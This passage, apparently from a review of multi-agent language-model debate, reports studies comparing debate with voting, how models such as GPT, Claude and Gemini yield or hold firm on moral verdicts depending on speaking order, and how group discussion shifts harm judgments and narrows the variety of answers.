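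The outcome also depends on what researchers compare discussion with. Choi and colleagues found that the way an agent's final answer was extracted could reverse the result. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% under an older method that marked some correct answers as wrong. When the agents had to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

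Another difficulty is that discussion takes more computation than a simple vote. Five agents that answer and then revise twice produce 15 answers, so a fair comparison would let the vote use 15 as well. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews studies that gave debate and voting the same computing budget. In these studies, debate among copies of the same model often failed to beat voting. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared discussion with a plain average, which gives the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. If discussion worked mainly by shifting the group towards its strongest member, a weighted average might achieve the same result with much less computation. They also used only small models and leave open whether the effect would hold for the strongest ones.

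### Which model gives way on a moral question

With moral questions, researchers can observe how a discussion changes the verdict, but they have no answer key for checking whether the verdict improved. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the poster, the other side, both or neither, or say that the post gave too little information.

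In one format, two models gave verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds in all.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT rarely changed its verdict, so when it and Gemini discussed a case and agreed, they usually agreed on GPT's verdict. This affected the outcome because GPT was also the most lenient model. Its first verdict cleared the poster of blame in 79% to 85% of disputes, while Gemini's did so in about half. If a similar pair discussed whether a joke about a neighbouring country was demeaning, the result could depend less on the arguments than on which model was less likely to change its verdict.

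GPT held to verdicts it had already given, but when the models answered in turn, it became the most likely of the three to adopt a verdict it had just seen. If Claude went first, GPT agreed with it in the first round in nearly 90% of disputes. If GPT went first, Claude agreed only about 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier verdict in a round multiplied the odds of GPT choosing the same one by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude.

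When all three models spoke in turn, they reached agreement on nearly every dispute, but the speaking order could change their verdict. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the verdicts cleared the poster. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A developer who lets models speak in turn should therefore at least vary the order and check whether the verdict changes.

Instructions only partly changed these habits. When the researchers told the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often, but GPT remained the least flexible. The pairs did not agree more often, apparently because the two models in a pair switched to different verdicts. The researchers ran each debate once, and the models date from early 2025, so their habits may not carry over to their successors.

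### Copies that accept more harm together

Discussion can shift moral judgments even among copies of one model. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful action was, from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The groups talked for six rounds, and then each copy gave a private rating.

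All six models rated such direct harm as more acceptable after discussing it in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, group discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. The conversation may not be the only cause, because a model that reconsidered its own answer for six rounds might also have shifted. In the rerun of South Korea's nuclear poll, agents shifted even without partners.

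Human groups show a similar shift, but apparently for different reasons. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research in which people in groups became more sensitive to an action's consequences without caring less about moral rules. Among the models, groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large, while groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with worse overall outcomes. A simulated discussion could therefore shift in the same direction as a human one and still be a poor model of why people change their minds.

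### Better answers and better representation

When a group counts disks, losing a minority opinion does no harm if that opinion was wrong. But suppose six in ten people find a joke harmless, four in ten find it demeaning, and a panel of ten models splits the same way. If the models then talk until all ten call the joke harmless, the panel's vote no longer shows that four in ten people find it demeaning.

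Models can agree on questions that divide people. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the Reddit disputes on which human commenters disagreed most, yet pairs of models ended in agreement on 83% to 91% of them when they answered at the same time. This agreement could be useful if the models had found a compromise, but the commenters never judged the result.

Discussion can also improve the quality of answers while reducing their variety. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested five models from different families on creative tasks. On one set of tasks, debate raised the quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 compared with voting, but the variety of results across sessions fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Quality also rose and variety fell on a second set. A modified form of debate restored the variety with little loss of quality. However, even varied answers may not match the range of opinion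 in a population.

The conference-paper task comes closest to linking accuracy with human judgment, because the models had to predict whether people had accepted or rejected each paper. Discussion improved those predictions. Because the models were scored only on that decision, the results could not show whether they reproduced the reviewers' disagreements or reasons. Researchers could test directly how well models represent people by comparing the models' votes, before and after discussion, with those of people who had discussed the same question. They made that comparison when they reran the Korean poll with agents, and discussion did not reliably bring the agents closer to the real panel.
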